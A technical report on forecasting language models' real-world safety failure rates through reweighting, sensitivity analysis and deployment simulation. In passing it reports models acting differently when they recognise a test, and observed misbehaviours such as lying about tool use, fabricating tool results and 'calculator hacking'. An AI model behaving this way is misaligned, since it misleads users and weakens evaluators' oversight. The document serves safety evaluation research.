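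The effects also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Presenting requests as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, while framing them as real or graded lowered it by up to 44 points in other models. Across all models and framings, 21 of 140 effects were statistically significant.

These results apply mainly to small models, which recognise tests less well than models from leading laboratories. On chat transcripts, the best open model in the study had an AUROC of 0.714. Some models mostly recognised the format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which format and purpose varied independently, the AUROC of one Gemma 2 model fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance.

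Other experiments change a model's internal activity instead of the prompt. Li and colleagues cite several, including Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 4.7, in which strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with test recognition changed safety-related behaviour. This is stronger evidence that recognition can affect behaviour, because the prompt stays the same. However, the intervention may affect more than the model's belief about being tested.

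The direction of the effect can also vary. A model may refuse more often because it suspects a safety test, or take a harmful action because it believes that a simulation has no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, and links the belief that a request is a test of capabilities to compliance. An analyst therefore can't tell from an overall rate of awareness whether the estimated failure rate is too low or too high.

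Suppose a model recognises 80% of evaluation prompts as tests and never mistakes real use for a test. If recognising a test halves its chance of failure on every kind of prompt, an estimated failure rate of 0.197% would correspond to a true rate of 0.328%. If it doubles that chance, the true rate would be 0.109%.

Giving more weight to responses in which the model shows no suspicion would not fully correct for this, because a model that identifies 80% of tests but says so in 2.3% of interactions would leave most of the affected responses unmarked.

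### Traffic that changes after release

The weights are fitted to the deployment prompts that the analyst sampled, but users may send different prompts once the new model is available. If the failure rate in each category stays the same, moving a share d of traffic between categories changes the overall rate by at most d times the gap between the highest and lowest category rates. In the worked example this gap is 9.9 percentage points, so moving 2% of traffic from benign to adversarial prompts would double the failure rate.

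The analyst can correct this kind of change after release by taking a new sample of prompts and refitting the weights. Nobody has to grade new responses, as long as the new prompts overlap with the evaluation.

Shifts are harder to correct when users adapt to the model's weaknesses. Suppose 10% of the adversarial prompts in the worked example always succeed and the other 90% never do. Attackers share the prompts that work, which become nine times as common relative to the rest. Half of all adversarial prompts now succeed, and the overall failure rate rises from 0.197% to 0.397%. Each of the three categories keeps its previous share of traffic, so refitting the weights on category labels would not change the estimate. More detailed features could reveal the change, but only if they distinguish the successful attacks from the others.

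Before a release, the best available evidence comes from previous ones. A developer can compare prompts from just before and just after an earlier launch and calculate how much the reweighted estimate would have changed. This is only a rough guide to the next launch.

### Sensitivity analysis with Γ

An analyst who can't measure a hidden shift can still use sensitivity analysis to calculate how much a shift of a given size would change the estimate. In *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021) developed one version for policy trials, where a job training programme might work in one city but not in another because of unrecorded differences.

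In terms of prompts, the correct weight for prompt x in context u is

q(x, u)/p(x, u) = w(x) · z(x, u), where z(x, u) = q(u|x)/p(u|x)

The analyst knows or can estimate w(x), but not z(x, u). For each prompt, z averages 1 over the contexts in the evaluation, because Σ p(u|x) z(x, u) = Σ q(u|x) = 1. Nie and colleagues assume that z always lies between 1/Γ and Γ for some Γ ≥ 1. If Γ = 2, each context is between half and twice as common in deployment as in the evaluation for the same kind of prompt.

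Let f_P(x) and f_Q(x) be the average failure rates at x in the evaluation and in deployment. Since f_Q(x) is the average of z(x, u) f(x, u) over the evaluation contexts,

f_P(x)/Γ ≤ f_Q(x) ≤ Γ · f_P(x)

Weighting each side by w(x) and averaging over P shows that the deployment failure rate lies between θ/Γ and Γθ, where θ now stands for the reweighted rate. The upper limit is exact when f_P(x) is at most 1/(1 + Γ) for every kind of prompt. If f_P(x) is higher for some kinds of prompt, the requirement that z averages 1 gives a lower limit on their share of safe responses, which makes the upper limit on failures tighter than Γθ.

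| Γ | Lowest deployment failure rate | Highest deployment failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197% | 0.197% |
| 1.5 | 0.13% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.39% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.9% |

The failure rate reaches the highest value in each row only if the hidden factor predicts failure perfectly and makes failures more common in every category at once. Real shifts may do less harm. In the example of attackers who share successful prompts, those prompts become five times as common among adversarial prompts, so Γ has to be at least 5. The highest rate in the table for Γ = 5 is 0.99%, but the actual rate is 0.397% because the other two categories don't change.

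#### Keeping the features balanced

Nie and colleagues calculate limits from a sample using linear programming, which finds the highest or lowest value of a sum subject to constraints. The program sets a multiplier zᵢ between 1/Γ and Γ for each graded example. Their main improvement is to require the adjusted weights to still match the recorded features of the target population. Without this constraint, the weights could overrepresent young people, for example, even when the analyst knows the age distribution in both cities.

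Without the constraint on the average of z, the program could double the weight of every failure and halve the weight of every safe response, which would raise the upper limit on a self-normalised failure rate at Γ = 2 from 0.39% to 0.78%. Matching further features helps much less when failures are rare, because doubling the weight of one benign failure in 1,000 barely changes the average features of benign prompts, and tiny changes in the weights of the safe responses can offset that change.

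These limits don't include sampling error. If the 1,000 prompts in the worked example produce no benign failures, as is likely, the estimate is about 0.10%. With Γ = 2, the range would be 0.05% to 0.20%, which only just includes the true rate even if there is no hidden shift. A cautious analyst would double the upper confidence limit, from about 1.5% to about 3%.

### How large should Γ be?

An analyst can choose Γ by leaving out a recorded feature and measuring how much the weights change. If the hidden factor is no more important than that feature, a Γ that covers this change should also cover the hidden factor. In the worked example, this method gives very different values of Γ depending on which label the analyst leaves out.

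| Categories that the analyst merges | Estimate after merging | Γ needed to cover the change in weights |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline and adversarial | 0.307% | 3.75 |
| Benign and borderline | 1.28% | 24 |

Merging borderline and adversarial prompts into one category gives both a weight of 0.0375, which is 3.75 times the correct weight of 0.01 for adversarial prompts. Merging benign and borderline prompts gives both a weight of 1.99, which is 24 times the correct weight of 0.083 for borderline prompts. The estimates change much less, by factors of about 1.6 and 6.5. An analyst who used Γ = 24 as a benchmark would get a range too wide to be useful.

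More fundamentally, the data do not determine Γ. They include only the features someone thought to record, and a hidden factor could be more or less important than those. Asiaee, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift*, recommend a similar comparison with observed features for their own method, but describe it as a rough heuristic. Nie and colleagues suggest reporting results for a wide range of Γ and asking experts which values are realistic.

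Steingrimsson and colleagues instead start from a plausible range for how common the outcome is in the target population and work out which parameter values would produce that range. For a safety evaluation, the range could come from an earlier model's failure rate in production. If reweighting gave 0.2% for that model and its true rate was 0.3%, a factor of 1.5 would be a reasonable minimum for the next model, assuming the two evaluations have similar flaws.

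An analyst can also report the tipping point, the smallest shift that would change the decision. If a developer's limit is 0.5%, the worked example reaches that limit at Γ = 2.54. This avoids choosing a single value of Γ in advance, but someone still has to judge whether a factor of 2.54 is plausible.

### Bounds on the change in failure

The Γ model requires every deployment context to appear in the evaluation. If the evaluators never turn on memory, z is infinite for users who have it, and no finite value of Γ is correct. No finite Γ is correct either if a model recognises some evaluation prompts as tests but never suspects a test in deployment. In that case, z is zero for the state of suspicion, which is below 1/Γ for every finite Γ, even if the suspicion hardly affects the failure rate.

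Asiaee and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the change in outcomes directly. They assume that, among people with the same recorded features, each outcome is between 1/Λ and Λ times as likely in the target population as in the trial. With only two outcomes, safe and unsafe, the arithmetic is the same as before, so Λ = 2 also gives a range of 0.10% to 0.39%. But Λ covers all causes of a changed failure rate together, including new tools, missing memory and test recognition. If test recognition halves the chance of failure on 80% of prompts, no finite Γ is large enough to cover the change, but Λ = 1.67 is.

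Their simulations included a hidden factor that differed between the two populations. An ordinary 95% interval, calculated without accounting for this factor, contained the true effect only about 70% of the time. The limits for Λ = 2 always contained it but were about 3.5 times as wide. Larger trials made the ordinary interval narrower and even less likely to contain the true effect.

Two other methods let the analyst specify a particular shift instead of a maximum. Steingrimsson and colleagues multiply the odds of the outcome by a constant, e^η. In the worked example, doubling the odds of failure on every prompt gives a failure rate of 0.38%, and halving them gives 0.10%. Of the four methods, theirs is the closest to safety evaluation, because they designed it to estimate a model's performance in a new population.

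Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, add or subtract an amount that can differ between groups. This suits an evaluation with known flaws that bias its results in opposite directions. Suppose the analyst believes that benign prompts fail twice as often in deployment because the grader ignored vulnerable users, but that adversarial prompts fail half as often because the evaluators picked unusually effective attacks. The overall failure rate is then 0.269%. The analyst has to supply both adjustments because, as Dahabreh and colleagues note, the data can't identify them.

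Neither Γ nor Λ accounts for deployment prompts whose recorded features never occur in the evaluation, so the analyst has to add the uncovered share separately. In the worked example with Γ = 2, an uncovered share of 1% would raise the upper limit from 0.39% to about 1.4%.

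## Tests of reweighting on language model evaluations

Several research groups have used density ratio weights to predict language models' performance on ungraded prompts, and some then graded those prompts to check the predictions. Nearly all of these tests concern performance on exam questions, code quality or people's preferences, which are much easier to estimate than a rare failure rate.

### Least-squares weights on exam questions

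Zhang, Belloni and colleagues (2025), in *Fisher Random Walk*, came closest to the uLSIF procedure. They took 100 questions from each of five medical and biological topics in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge. Alpaca, LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4o answered them. GPT-4 then compared each pair of models' answers to each question 100 times, choosing the better answer each time. The researchers used these choices to test whether one model was significantly better than another on each topic.

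They then tried to use the results for clinical knowledge to estimate those for college medicine. A neural network turned each question into 256 numbers, and principal component analysis reduced these to six, a number chosen by cross-validation. They computed the weights with RuLSIF, the relative version of uLSIF. The weighted results closely matched those computed directly from the college medicine questions and differed noticeably from the unweighted clinical results. With medical genetics as the target, the weighted results visibly differed from the direct ones. They had reason to expect this, because a plot of the embeddings showed much less overlap between the clinical and genetics questions.

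The study presents the agreement as diagrams of p-values, so it gives no numerical error for the size of any difference between models. The task was also fairly easy, since unweighted results would already get most comparisons right. GPT-4o came first on every topic, and GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 generally beat the two weaker models. Repeating each comparison 100 times makes the result for each prompt more precise, but each topic is still a sample of only 100 prompts.

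### Least-squares weights with a known target

Outside language models, Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, measured the error of uLSIF estimates on a badly skewed sample. They wanted an early estimate of the share of Japanese job changers whose pay rises by more than 10%. The official figure takes 6 to 13 months to appear. A private employment agency has its data within a day, but handles less than 5% of job changes. In late 2018, its clients were 31 years old on average, compared with 40 for all full-time job changers, and 79% of them had degrees, compared with 35%.

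Takada and Izumi used uLSIF to weight the agency's clients so that they resembled job changers in earlier government surveys. They compared their estimates with the official figures for half-year periods between 2013 and 2018. For each estimate, they used only past official figures.

| Method | Mean absolute error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Extrapolation from a year earlier | 2.55 |
| uLSIF weights on three attributes | 1.85 |
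| uLSIF weights on all nine attributes | 1.82 |
| Nine-attribute weights plus a random forest | 1.60 |

The random forest prediction model was trained on the weighted clients and applied to the survey sample. Twelve combinations of weights and prediction models had smaller errors than extrapolation, and the improvement was statistically significant for six.

However, all the weighted estimates include a further correction. Takada and Izumi judged that nine attributes, such as age, education and industry, were too few for the covariate shift assumption to hold, so they multiplied each estimate by a constant β. This is the average ratio of the official figure to the weighted estimate in earlier periods. They do not report the error of the weighted estimates without β. The extrapolation also rescales the agency's raw figure by its ratio to the official one, but takes that ratio from a single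 period a year earlier. Some of the improvement may therefore come from averaging the ratio over several periods instead of from the weights.

A developer could likewise use the ratio of an earlier model's true failure rate to its reweighted estimate as a correction, not only to help choose Γ.

### Clipped weights on coding benchmarks

In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark from its results on an old one. They tested four CodeLlama models, using results on 992 tasks from HumanEval and its variants to predict scores on 1,140 BigCodeBench tasks, and vice versa. The language model BERT turned each prompt into 768 numbers. Two neural networks, called importance weighted autoencoders, then estimated how likely each prompt was under the old and new benchmarks, and the prompt's weight was the ratio of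 the two estimates.

The main outcome was CodeBLEU, which scores generated code from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles a reference solution. The table gives absolute errors in hundredths of a point, averaged over the four models and both directions.

| Method | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Autoencoder weights, clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.1 |
| Autoencoder weights, four other clipping levels | 2.2 to 2.8 |
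| Linear or ridge regression | 1.7 |
| Ratio of two Gaussian mixture densities | 29 |

The study has no unweighted baseline, but the regression errors suggest what its error would be. When the two benchmarks swap roles, each regression error keeps its size and changes sign, as it would if the regression ignored the prompts and predicted one benchmark's average score for the other. If the regressions did this, the benchmarks' average scores differed by only 1.7 points before weighting, and the best weights removed just over a third of that gap.

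Even this gain depends on clipping the weights at the 90th percentile. At the other four clipping levels, the weights did worse than regression. Shi, Jiang and colleagues chose the 90th percentile by comparing errors on the target benchmark, which an analyst can't do before knowing the target scores. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that weights based on embeddings can become highly unbalanced under a large shift, and its method reduces the influence of extreme weights.

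The method did worse on the outcome closest to safety, a score for security flaws in the generated code, with errors of about 4 points. The errors in the two directions were again nearly equal and opposite (−3.9 and 4.3 points for the smallest model), which suggests that the weights hardly changed the estimates. Sample size also mattered, with one CodeBLEU error reaching 17 points when the researchers cut both benchmarks to 100 prompts.

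### Predictions for later users

Differences between benchmarks only roughly approximate changes in what users send. Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, used real changes over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. They trained a score on language model judges' verdicts and wanted to know how well it would predict people's choices in a later period.

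The researchers had 2,816 early comparisons with people's choices, 3,590 from a middle period with judges' verdicts, and 1,499 later comparisons. No user appeared in more than one group. They kept people's choices in the later group hidden until they had fixed the analysis. They estimated the density ratios with a classifier and combined them with outcome models in a doubly robust estimate. In a separate test, they created a shift in the ages of people in Californian census data and predicted who earned more than $50,000.

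| Estimate of the AUROC | Chatbot Arena | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome model without weights | 0.797 | 0.707 |
| Weighted correction from the true labels only | 0.825 | 0.838 |
| Weighted corrections from both sets of labels | 0.848 | 0.866 |
| Value after revealing the outcomes | 0.810 to 0.812 | 0.855 |

On the income data, both weighted corrections brought the estimate much closer to the revealed value. On Chatbot Arena, the unweighted estimate was off by about 0.014 and the full method's estimate by about 0.037. The full method's 95% interval, 0.814 to 0.881, narrowly excluded the revealed values.

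The comparison is slightly unfair to the full method, which estimates how well a score would perform if it were trained on an unlimited number of judges' verdicts. The revealed values are for scores trained on a limited sample, which probably perform a little worse. Still, the Chatbot Arena result gives no clear evidence that weighting improved the prediction for later users.

### What the proofs assume

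Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, define a deployment-weighted score for evaluations in which experts grade only some responses. Cheap signals, such as the verdicts of a language model judge, are available for all of them. The estimate is

ȳ_graded − βᵀ(s̄_graded − s̄_all)

Here ȳ is the average expert grade and s̄ is the average of the cheap signals, both self-normalised with the deployment weights. The coefficients β, which are unrelated to the Japanese study's β, are fitted to make the estimate as precise as possible. The term in brackets corrects for any difference between the expert-graded responses and the rest. It averages zero in large samples, so even a biased judge doesn't bias the result.

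The researchers prove that, in large samples, this estimate follows a normal distribution around the true deployment score. Compared with expert grades alone, the cheap signals multiply the variance by

1 − (1 − π)R²

where π is the share of responses that experts grade and R² measures how well the signals predict the weighted grades. If experts grade a tenth of the responses and R² is 0.5, the variance falls by 45%.

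Even with perfect signals, the estimate can't be more precise than it would be if experts graded every response. The method therefore saves expert time, but an evaluation like the worked example usually lacks benign failures, and the method can't make up for that.

The proof also assumes covariate shift and a density ratio that is known and bounded above. *Fisher Random Walk* makes the same assumptions about the ratio in its proof for weighted comparisons. Neither proof accounts for the errors in fitted weights that uLSIF would introduce.

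Zhang, Lyu and colleagues measured accuracy at different values of one property, such as a question's difficulty or length. Across eight benchmarks and three models, with 50 to 200 expert labels for 500 questions, the mean squared error was about 5.5 times lower with cheap signals added than with the expert labels alone. This supports the use of cheap signals, but it is not evidence about the weights, because the experiments did not test the deployment-weighted score.

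### Toxicity and direct evidence on safety

In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) applied density ratio weights to a safety measure, but in the opposite direction, reweighting general chat prompts to match red-teaming prompts, which people write to try to provoke harmful answers. They had toxicity scores for a model's responses to 40,000 chat prompts and wanted an upper limit on the median score for 38,961 red-teaming prompts. They estimated the weights with a classifier trained on text embeddings.

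Their method uses rejection sampling, which keeps each prompt with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight. The kept prompts approximate a sample from the target distribution. The researchers then use these prompts to calculate an upper limit, which they raise to allow for uncertainty in the weights.

The unweighted limit was 0.00078, slightly below the observed median of 0.00083. The weighted limit was 0.01541, which is valid but almost 19 times the observed median. A median is also a poor test for rare failures, because it can be the same whether 0.2% or 20% of responses are toxic. In the worked example, rejection sampling would keep all 200 benign prompts but only about 5 borderline prompts and 1 adversarial one. The expected number of failures among them is 0.4.

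*PromptShift-CRC* (2026) tested weights for controlling the toxicity of text from GPT-2 and a small Qwen model as the mix of prompts changed. Density ratio weights and kernel weights gave similar results.

No published study appears to have applied least-squares weights to a safety evaluation and checked the result against failure rates after release. Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on ordinary classifiers. Yu and colleagues weighted refusal rates by prevalence to illustrate the idea, but had no production failure rates to compare the results with. Williams and colleagues had production rates, but used them to judge other kinds of forecast.

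### Why accuracy results do not carry over

The average error of 1.1 points on the coding benchmarks is more than five times the weighted failure rate in the worked example. The worked example also requires a much larger correction. Its raw failure rate is 28 times the weighted one, while the coding benchmarks probably differed by less than 2 points.

MMLU's topics divide questions by subject, but safety evaluators often choose prompts because an earlier model failed on them, which makes the problem harder. Suppose an earlier model failed on 2% of the prompts of some kind, and the new model fails on 30% of those but only 0.4% of the rest. The new model's true failure rate on this kind of prompt is about 1%. An evaluation built only from the earlier model's failures would give a rate of 30%, and weighting by kind of prompt would not correct this error. The potential error is smaller when mistakes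 are common. If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, choosing the hardest questions can raise its measured error rate at most fivefold.

Rare failures are also hard to locate. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compares results from 5 and 150 responses to each of 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts. In one set of results, the share of unsafe responses was 0.63% in both cases, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 84 to 290. In another set, the share rose from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of such prompts rose from 771 to 1,554.

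A weighted failure rate, unlike a raw one, depends on which prompts fail. An analyst who sees only 84 of the 290 prompts also has less evidence for choosing features that predict failure.

Other methods estimate the chance of a rare failure on a given prompt more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful responses more often, and weights the responses to correct for the difference. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) needs no second model. It uses the original model's internal activity to find partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure, and devotes more of the sampling to those.

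Either method could supply a better estimate of f(x), which an analyst could then multiply by the density ratio. Like repeated responses, a better estimate would help only if the failures were spread over many benign prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses fixed sets of prompts and leaves estimates for real users' prompts to future work.

### A test that would settle the question

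A decisive test needs data from before and after a release. Beforehand, the analyst would fix the features, kernel width, penalty and clipping rule, then record a predicted failure rate and confidence interval for each harm category. Afterward, the developer would grade a random sample of real conversations with the same grader.

The analyst could then refit the weights to the new prompts to measure how much of the error came from changes in traffic. The developer could also run the model on the new prompts in the test environment. If the failure rate there differed from the production rate by more than sampling error, something other than the prompts must have changed, such as the safeguards, the available tools or the model's recognition of a test.

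The test should also compare the predictions with the raw failure rate, simple category weights and the previous model's rate in production. Fitting uLSIF to embeddings is worth the extra work only if it predicts better than these. A prediction for one release could be accurate by luck, so the test would have to cover several releases.

It would also have to be large. At a failure rate of 0.197%, the developer would need to grade about 51,000 conversations to find 100 failures, which would give a standard error of about 10% of the rate. For the same precision, the evaluation in the worked example would need about 122,000 prompts in its current mix, even with exact weights. The most efficient mix, about 86% benign, 10% borderline and 4% adversarial, would need about 33,000.

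Researchers without access to production data could run a more limited test on WildChat. They would grade an open model's responses to a large random sample of prompts, then build a skewed evaluation that overrepresents prompts on which an older model failed. An analyst who saw only the grades in that evaluation would reweight them to estimate the failure rate for the whole sample. Because the model and grader would be the same for the evaluation and the full sample, this would test the weights and features without the effects of later drift or of the model recognizing that it is being tested.

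## Running the candidate model on deployment prompts instead

Anyone who has the deployment prompts needed to fit the weights can usually run the candidate model on them, grade the responses and count the failures. This requires no features or fitted ratio, and it works even if the evaluation misses some kinds of deployment prompt. It is also more precise for the same amount of grading. In the worked example, a failure rate estimated from 1,000 randomly chosen deployment prompts has a standard deviation of 0.140 percentage points, compared with 0.218 for 1,000 evaluation prompts with exact weights.

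Both errors are large relative to a true rate of 0.197%, but automated grading makes it practical to use hundreds of thousands of prompts. OpenAI has done this for several releases and compared the results with what happened afterwards.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model and delete everything after each one. The candidate model then writes the next response. GPT-5 Thinking, following written instructions, grades each response for known failures, and the share it flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model.

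They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern the content of a response, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

At the worked example's failure rate, 200,000 prompts give a standard error of about 5% of the rate. But failures in many of the 20 categories are much rarer. A failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 responses would appear about ten times in 200,000, so the standard error would be about a third of the rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the practical limit at one failure in 200,000 messages.

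The sample also leaves out a lot of traffic, including API requests, conversations with attached files, and conversations from business accounts or users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining conversations.

Running the model on ordinary prompts can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, which reweighting a fixed set of graded results can't do. For example, GPT-5.1 showed a new behaviour called calculator hacking, using its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and found that the audit would have caught this behaviour before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in the period, so this result gives little evidence of how often such an audit would miss one.

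### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered final forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use but a day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. The table shows failures per 100,000 responses for five of the 20 categories.

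| Failure | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was excellent, since it anticipated a threefold rise that nobody could have predicted from the previous model's rate. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted a fall, but the rate more than tripled.

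#### Compared with adversarially chosen prompts

OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, which are production prompts that made earlier models fail. Williams and colleagues compared how well these results and the simulation predicted whether a failure would become more or less common. Challenging Prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 comparisons over the three releases. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

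The simulation does better than Challenging Prompts, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremism. No model gave an unsafe response on the test in those three comparisons, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine out of ten comparisons and Challenging Prompts in seven. Over all 27 comparisons, including those where little changed, the simulation is right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

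Williams and colleagues also converted the Challenging Prompts results into production rates for GPT-5.4, using the relationship between the two in earlier models. The simulation was more accurate than these converted rates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). They don't treat this as a confirmed result, because they had to fix an error in the conversion after seeing the outcomes.

#### Compared with the previous model's rate

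A much simpler forecast assumes that nothing will change and reuses last year's numbers. The simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measured how improbable each forecast made the observed number of failures, so common failures counted most, and three categories almost entirely determined the result. The simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and gained nearly as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts. Its gains and losses in the other 17 categories almost cancelled out. A test that depends on three categories has little power, so the result doesn't show that the simulation is useless, but it also provides no evidence that the simulation is more accurate overall than the simpler forecast.

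Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most for a release decision. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, so a developer can't use the simulation only where it works well.

### Errors from the environment and errors from the prompts

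A forecast can be wrong because users sent different prompts to the new model, or because the model behaved differently in the simulation than in production. To separate these two causes, Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.4 again after its release, on its own production prompts.

| Source of error | Rates compared |
|---|---|
| Environment | GPT-5.4 simulated on its own prompts, and GPT-5.4 in production |
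| Prompt shift | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's prompts, and GPT-5.4 simulated on its own |
| Both | GPT-5.4 simulated on GPT-5.2's prompts, and GPT-5.4 in production |

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment alone accounted for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the production system, which they have since fixed.

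This decomposition shows that, even with exact weights and complete overlap, reweighting can only recover the model's failure rate on deployment prompts in the test environment. The second simulation measured that rate directly, and for calculator hacking it was still too low by a factor of at least eight. Better features, a better fit or more prompts would not reduce that error.

The simulation started with real prompts from the previous release, so there was little prompt shift to correct. The finding therefore doesn't mean that prompt shift is generally unimportant. The shift is much larger with adversarial prompts, as in the worked example. Reweighting could remove most of the resulting error, but it would not reduce the environment error.

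#### Cancelling the environment error

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports the relative change between two simulations, one running GPT-5.5 and the other running the new GPT-5.6 Sol, both on GPT-5.5's prompts. If the simulated environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out of the relative change. The card forecasts, for example, that disallowed sexual content will rise by 40%, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of responses.

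Multiplying the old model's production rate by the predicted change gives a corrected forecast for the new model. In the GPT-5.4 data, the simulated rate of hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000, a factor of 1.76. Multiplying the old model's production rate of 17.9 by this factor gives about 31, which is closer to the actual 39.0 than the original forecast of 25.1. But the environment evidently doesn't affect every model equally, because the correction helps only a little across the nine kinds of disallowed content. It reduces the average error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4 and makes some forecasts worse, including the one for sexual content.

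By the time of the GPT-5.6 card, the median environment error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Because the software had changed, OpenAI could no longer fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with production rates. Any forecasting procedure, including reweighting, must stay fixed long enough for someone to check it.

### Whether the model can tell

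Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test than traditional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own responses and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classed 5.38% of production conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of traditional evaluations, including coding tasks and competition mathematics. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

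Reweighting doesn't make any of these test prompts look real, so it keeps whatever error recognition causes, which the simulation largely avoids.

The advantage is smaller for agents that use tools. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with another language model generating the tool outputs. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. That traffic came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may reflect how readily each model mentions a test. The simulation flagged 34 severe misaligned actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer than Sol after excluding tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, but this would not exclude cases where a model recognised a test without writing it down.

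### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the company can't run a model on private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their simulations with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat simulations still correctly predicted which of two models would fail more often in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

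*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. WildChat prompts elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at close to its production rate, even though people wrote them at least a year before that model existed. For six kinds of failure that mostly arise when a model works with tools, the forecast errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with the average factor of 3.6 that the paper gives for misaligned behaviour as a whole, unless a few very large errors account for most of the 37-fold difference. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

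An outside researcher could try to close the gap by weighting WildChat prompts to resemble recent traffic. In the comparison, real recent prompts brought the average error down to 1.75, so approximating them with weights is unlikely to do better. Weighting also can't add the long tool-use tasks that WildChat lacks.

### Where weights may still help

#### Private prompts

A developer that can't share conversations may be able to share statistics about them. If the basis functions are fixed in advance, the only information uLSIF uses from the deployment sample is ĝ, a list of each basis function's average over that sample. The developer could publish 100 averages and no text, and an outside researcher could use them to weight the graded results of any public evaluation.

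This requires two changes to the usual procedure. The Gaussian bumps must be centred on public prompts, because centres on deployment prompts would reveal information about private messages. To choose the penalty by cross-validation, the researcher also needs separate averages for several parts of the deployment sample. These averages are enough because a fit's score depends on the held-out deployment prompts only through their average fitted weight, α̂ᵀĝ. The average of a very rare feature could still expose an individual user. A developer might add random noise to prevent this, which would affect the weights much as a smaller deployment sample would.

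#### Tools that nobody can rebuild

One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on the state of files, websites and services at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. An evaluation with its own working environment avoids this, and its tasks could be weighted to match the mix in deployment.

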